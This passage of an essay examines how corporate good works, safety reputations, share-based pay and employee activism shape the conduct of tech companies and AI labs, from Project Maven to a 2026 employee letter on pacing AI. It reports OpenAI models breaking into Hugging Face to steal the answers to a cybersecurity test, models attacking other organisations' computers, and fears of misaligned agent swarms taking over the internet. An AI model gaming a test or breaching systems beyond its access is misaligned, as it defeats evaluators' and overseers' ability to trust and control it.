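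In this research the harm comes first, so the good work looks more like making amends than licensing. Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong examined the opposite order in *License to Ill* (2013). Among 49 large American companies, those that had done more good went on to behave more irresponsibly. The link was stronger where the chief executive cared about appearing moral to others, which agrees with what Rotella and colleagues found about being observed. But the sample is small, and fast-growing companies may do more of everything, good and bad.

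### Reputation as insurance

Good works can encourage misconduct even if nobody at the company feels licensed by them. If they lead the public, judges and regulators to forgive the company more readily, it has less to lose from misconduct. Paul Godfrey and colleagues tested this in 2009 using 178 lawsuits and regulatory actions against American companies. When news of a case broke, the share price fell less if the company had a record of good works for society at large. Treating customers and suppliers well gave no such protection. Investors apparently expected people to see a generous company's offence as a mistake rather than a sign of bad character.

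Harrison Hong and colleagues found something similar in the penalties for companies that the American authorities had caught bribing foreign officials, in *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility*. Bribery cases are a good test because a prosecutor should care only about the offence and how far the company cooperated, whereas a customer may have sensible reasons to prefer a responsible company. Companies with better records of social responsibility paid smaller fines, even though their bribes did not seem less serious and they did not seem to cooperate more. Hong and colleagues conclude that prosecutors were subject to a halo effect, in which one good quality makes people judge everything else about someone more kindly. Prosecutors may also have seen signs of cooperation that the researchers could not measure.

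Admired good work can make a company less careful in the same way insurance can, because a company that won't bear the full cost of a scandal has less reason to prevent one. Suppose a company could remove a dangerous feature for $50 million, and leaving it in place carries a 20% chance of a scandal that leads to a $400 million penalty. The expected penalty is $80 million, so removing the feature is worthwhile. If admired good work halves the penalty, the expected penalty falls to $40 million, and the company can expect to save money by leaving the feature in place.

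Meta's good work gave it little visible protection in 2026. No one can know what the juries would have done if Meta had never released any software, but most jurors have probably never heard of React. A better reputation also wouldn't have made much difference to the penalty in New Mexico, where the law sets it per violation.

### When a reputation binds the company

A public reputation for safety can have the opposite effect, because the company can lose it. Suppose that in the same example a scandal would also cost the company $300 million in business from customers who had trusted it to be safe.

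| Company | Cost of a scandal | Expected cost at 20% | Worth spending $50 million to prevent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular reputation | $400 million | $80 million | Yes |
| Admired for unrelated good works, which halve the penalty | $200 million | $40 million | No |
| Admired for safety, which halves the penalty but adds $300 million in lost trust | $500 million | $100 million | Yes |

The figures are invented, but some evidence suggests that the last two rows describe a real difference. Jay Janney and Steve Gove studied companies caught backdating stock options, a practice that secretly increased executives' pay. They reported in a 2011 paper that a general reputation for social responsibility softened the fall in the share price, while a reputation for good governance made it worse, presumably because the offence then looked like hypocrisy.

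The kind of good work a company does affects how much incentive it has to make its products safer. Developers will go on trusting React whatever a court decides about Instagram, so React can protect Meta's reputation without giving Meta much reason to make Instagram safer. An AI lab known for safety has more to lose from a safety failure, but only if outsiders find out about it, and companies often control what outsiders know. A company that expects to keep its failures secret benefits from a reputation for safety without the added incentive to prevent them, which is another reason to worry about safetywashing.

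Public promises can also create legal risk. One of New Mexico's two cases against Meta was about misleading statements, so saying less would have reduced the company's risk there. Penalties for such statements should make companies more honest, but may also lead their lawyers to advise against promising anything.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appeals to reputation when he explains why the company exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the idea a "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that a lab has more influence on its rivals when it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

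Amodei is describing his own company, and he doesn't name the practices that spread in this way. His account is plausible for practices that rivals can adopt without giving up much. It is harder to apply to Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company dropped in February 2026. Anthropic's quarterly revenue still rose strongly that year, so either its customers and recruits did not punish it much, or the growth of the market hid the damage.

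### Pay for work that seems immoral

A company's reputation also affects whom it can hire and what it has to pay them. Economists expect unpleasant jobs to pay more than similar pleasant ones, since otherwise too few people would take them. In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber asked whether this applies to jobs that people find morally unpleasant.

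Schneider and colleagues found in Swiss labour-market data that work people regard as immoral pays more. This could have other causes, such as more profitable industries, so they also created a small labour market in a laboratory. Employers there had to pay more to fill jobs that involved doing something wrong, which shows that moral reluctance alone can raise pay. The researchers also measured how much each participant minded acting immorally. Those who minded least were the most likely to end up in the immoral jobs, and outside the laboratory they were also relatively more interested in industries that others consider immoral.

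If people who worry about teenagers refuse to work on Instagram, the people who design it will on average worry less. Such refusals may make the work more expensive, which gives the company a reason to do less of it, but they may also make the remaining work more harmful. An applicant who cares only about results would need to know which effect is larger, as well as how replaceable they are.

Several field experiments suggest that responsible employers can pay less. Vanessa Burbano advertised jobs in online labour markets and told some of the workers about the employer's charitable work. In one experiment, published in 2016, workers who were told asked for 44% less for the same job. Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real data-entry business and varied its job advertisements. Describing the work as socially oriented attracted 25% more applicants, about the same effect as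 a 36% wage rise. Those applicants were also more productive and made fewer mistakes (*Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, 2019).

Hedblom, List and colleagues found that an employer's good works attract better workers, while List and Momeni found that they make workers cheat more. These results are compatible because the first experiment measured who applies for a job and the second measured how people behave once they have it. Neither shows which effect would be larger in a company where people stay for years.

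### Recruiting through safety work

If these results carry over to AI labs, safety research may pay for itself through hiring. Suppose a lab employs 4,000 people at an average cost of $600,000 a year, and its reputation for safety lets it pay them 5% less. It would save $120 million a year, enough to employ a safety team of 200. The lab's managers could then support the team without caring about safety, and some of the benefit would go to the people who build and sell its models. Releasing free software can help with hiring in the same way, because engineers like to work at companies that make tools they admire.

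That would strengthen the purpose tie between the safety team and the core product. It would also give the team some protection, because managers who cut it would save its salaries but might have to pay the remaining staff more if those staff noticed and minded.

Nobody has measured such a discount at an AI lab, and it may not be large. Burbano's workers were bidding for small jobs, and a person can easily give up a few dollars to feel good about their work. AI researchers negotiate over life-changing sums, and several rich companies compete for them. Labs that talk a lot about safety also pay extremely well. Their reputation might still help them hire people whom money alone would not attract, or lose fewer of them to rivals.

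People who join a lab for its safety work can restrain it later, since they may leave if it stops caring about safety. They may also lend respectability to decisions they had no part in. Remmelt made this second point, arguing that a visible safety team helps a lab attract idealistic engineers. Which effect is stronger depends on what staff do when the company disappoints them. The resignations of 2024 and 2026 show that at least a few leave.

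### Staff whose wealth is in shares

AI labs pay much of their staff's compensation in shares. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that its prospectus had set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. An employee with $4 million in shares loses $200,000 if a delay to the next model lowers the price by 5%. The employee might still support the delay, but has a financial reason to oppose it.

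Money can also affect what people believe. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file on a real road accident and assigned one to play the injured motorcyclist and the other the driver he was suing. Each pair had to negotiate a settlement, and both students would lose money if they failed. Each student also guessed privately what a judge had awarded, and was paid a bonus for accuracy. The most the judge could award was $100,000, and those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,600 more than those playing the driver. When students learned their roles only after reading the file, the gap was about $6,900. Having a side had apparently changed how they read the evidence, even though they had a reason to be accurate.

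An employee judging whether a lab's safety research outweighs the risk of its products is in a similar position, with far more at stake and far weaker evidence. Employees can be biased without being dishonest. Outsiders should therefore be somewhat sceptical when well-paid staff conclude that their company does more good than harm, and somewhat more impressed when staff with large shareholdings say the opposite. Evan Hubinger's warning that AI could kill everyone is an example of the second, if he holds shares in Anthropic as most of its senior staff presumably do.

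Wealth can also make people freer. Someone who has already sold enough shares to live on can resign or complain more easily than an engineer with a mortgage and shares that vest next year. A stock market listing may therefore make some employees more independent once they are allowed to sell, and those with the strongest doubts may leave first.

### Google and Project Maven

The clearest case of staff changing a technology company's behaviour is Google's retreat from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. Within weeks, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the next year, and a few days later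 it published AI principles that ruled out building weapons.

The staff had several advantages. The contract was worth only millions of dollars to a company with annual revenue of over $100 billion, although some managers hoped it would lead to much more. AI specialists were scarce, and Google had hired many of them by presenting itself as a company that did good. The staff's protest is some evidence that recruiting people by appealing to their ideals can limit what a company does later.

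The protest changed what Google did and perhaps delayed Maven, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies, including the data analysis firm Palantir. Employees who objected to taking part in such work got what they wanted, unlike those who hoped that the military would go without it.

In February 2025, less than seven years after making its promise, Google removed the passage that ruled out weapons, along with one that ruled out surveillance violating international norms. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments that share their values should work together to support national security. The revised principles commit Google to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but do not ban weapons.

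Staff had less power by then. Google had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Military work had also become more acceptable in Silicon Valley after Russia invaded Ukraine. A promise that a company makes under pressure from its staff will probably last only as long as the pressure does, unless it is written into a contract or law.

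### What engineers do about their concerns

Maven was unusual in making the news. David Gray Widder, who later co-wrote the critique of open AI, and other colleagues studied what happens to ethical concerns that never do. For *It's about power* (2023), they surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, across five continents and in many kinds of organisation. The engineers' concerns ranged from single bugs to whether their whole industry should exist, and included military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance.

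Some engineers raised the problem with a manager, proposed a different design, refused a task or left, but many could not resolve it. Speaking up is risky for someone whose visa, health insurance or rent depends on the job, and managers had little reason to listen if a change would cost money. Concerns about small technical matters were easier to settle than concerns about what the company sold. Widder and colleagues conclude that training engineers to recognise ethical problems is not enough, because those they spoke to had often recognised the problem but lacked the power to do anything about it.

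People who volunteer for such a study probably have more concerns than most, so it can't show how common these experiences are. But it helps explain how a company can employ many conscientious people and still sell a harmful product. It also fits a September 2026 New York Times report, which Basu summarises, that leaders at OpenAI dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models attacked other organisations' computers.

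### The July 2026 letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies to stop using confidentiality agreements to prevent criticism. Six of them signed anonymously, The Hill reported. More than a hundred times as many people later signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of frontier companies that appeared on July 28, 2026.

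The signers wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers therefore asked the American government to support work with other countries on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, which might include ways to check that a rival has slowed down.

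A first-day copy of the letter's signature list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures, and Willison gives a later total of 1,324. Almost a quarter of the first-day signers (267) withheld their names, even though some of their own bosses had signed. Those bosses included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

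The letter came about a week after news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nolan notes that the signers did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one.

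This makes the letter very different from the Maven protest. Google's staff asked their own employer to give up a contract, and the employer resisted. The 2026 signers asked a government to do something that their employers also wanted, or at least were happy to support, and the companies gave up nothing when their staff signed. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, went further in a comment on the statement, saying he wanted labs to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

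The letter was still useful. A worried employee can't easily tell how many colleagues share the worry, and a government can more easily dismiss one company's warning as an attempt to hold back its rivals. After July, employees and governments could see that senior people at several competing companies agreed.

### What followed the letter

On September 12, less than a week after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that borrowed the letter's title. He said that labs must improve their models more slowly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer by helping to build its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that such a swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with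 the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to this at once. Agreements among companies in democracies and then with China would follow.

The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes mixed reactions from policymakers. A lawsuit filed by September 21 accused the four companies of breaking competition law by coordinating a slowdown, which could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Whatever its merits, the suit gives companies a reason to avoid agreements that the government has not authorised.

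The government's main response was a one-page accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed at the White House on September 29. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Basu reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". By his account, the White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is closer to the international effort that the signers had asked for.

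The accord leaves the companies to enforce their own promises, and the history of Google's weapons policy and Anthropic's promise to pause suggests that such promises may not last. Outside evaluators may turn out to be the most valuable part of the accord, because they would make it harder for a company to break a promise quietly.

On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

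The six-week delay is longer than the lead of under a month that CA23 expected Anthropic to have, and it is better evidence of restraint than the summer's suspended tests. It also suggests that a new stock market listing does not rule out a costly delay. But the company chose the length itself and announced it afterwards, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

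No one can say how much of this the letter caused. Amodei named faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face as his reasons, and both would have worried him without the letter. Staff pressure may have mattered more at OpenAI, where Sam Altman said in September that the company would postpone its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who will also expect a return.
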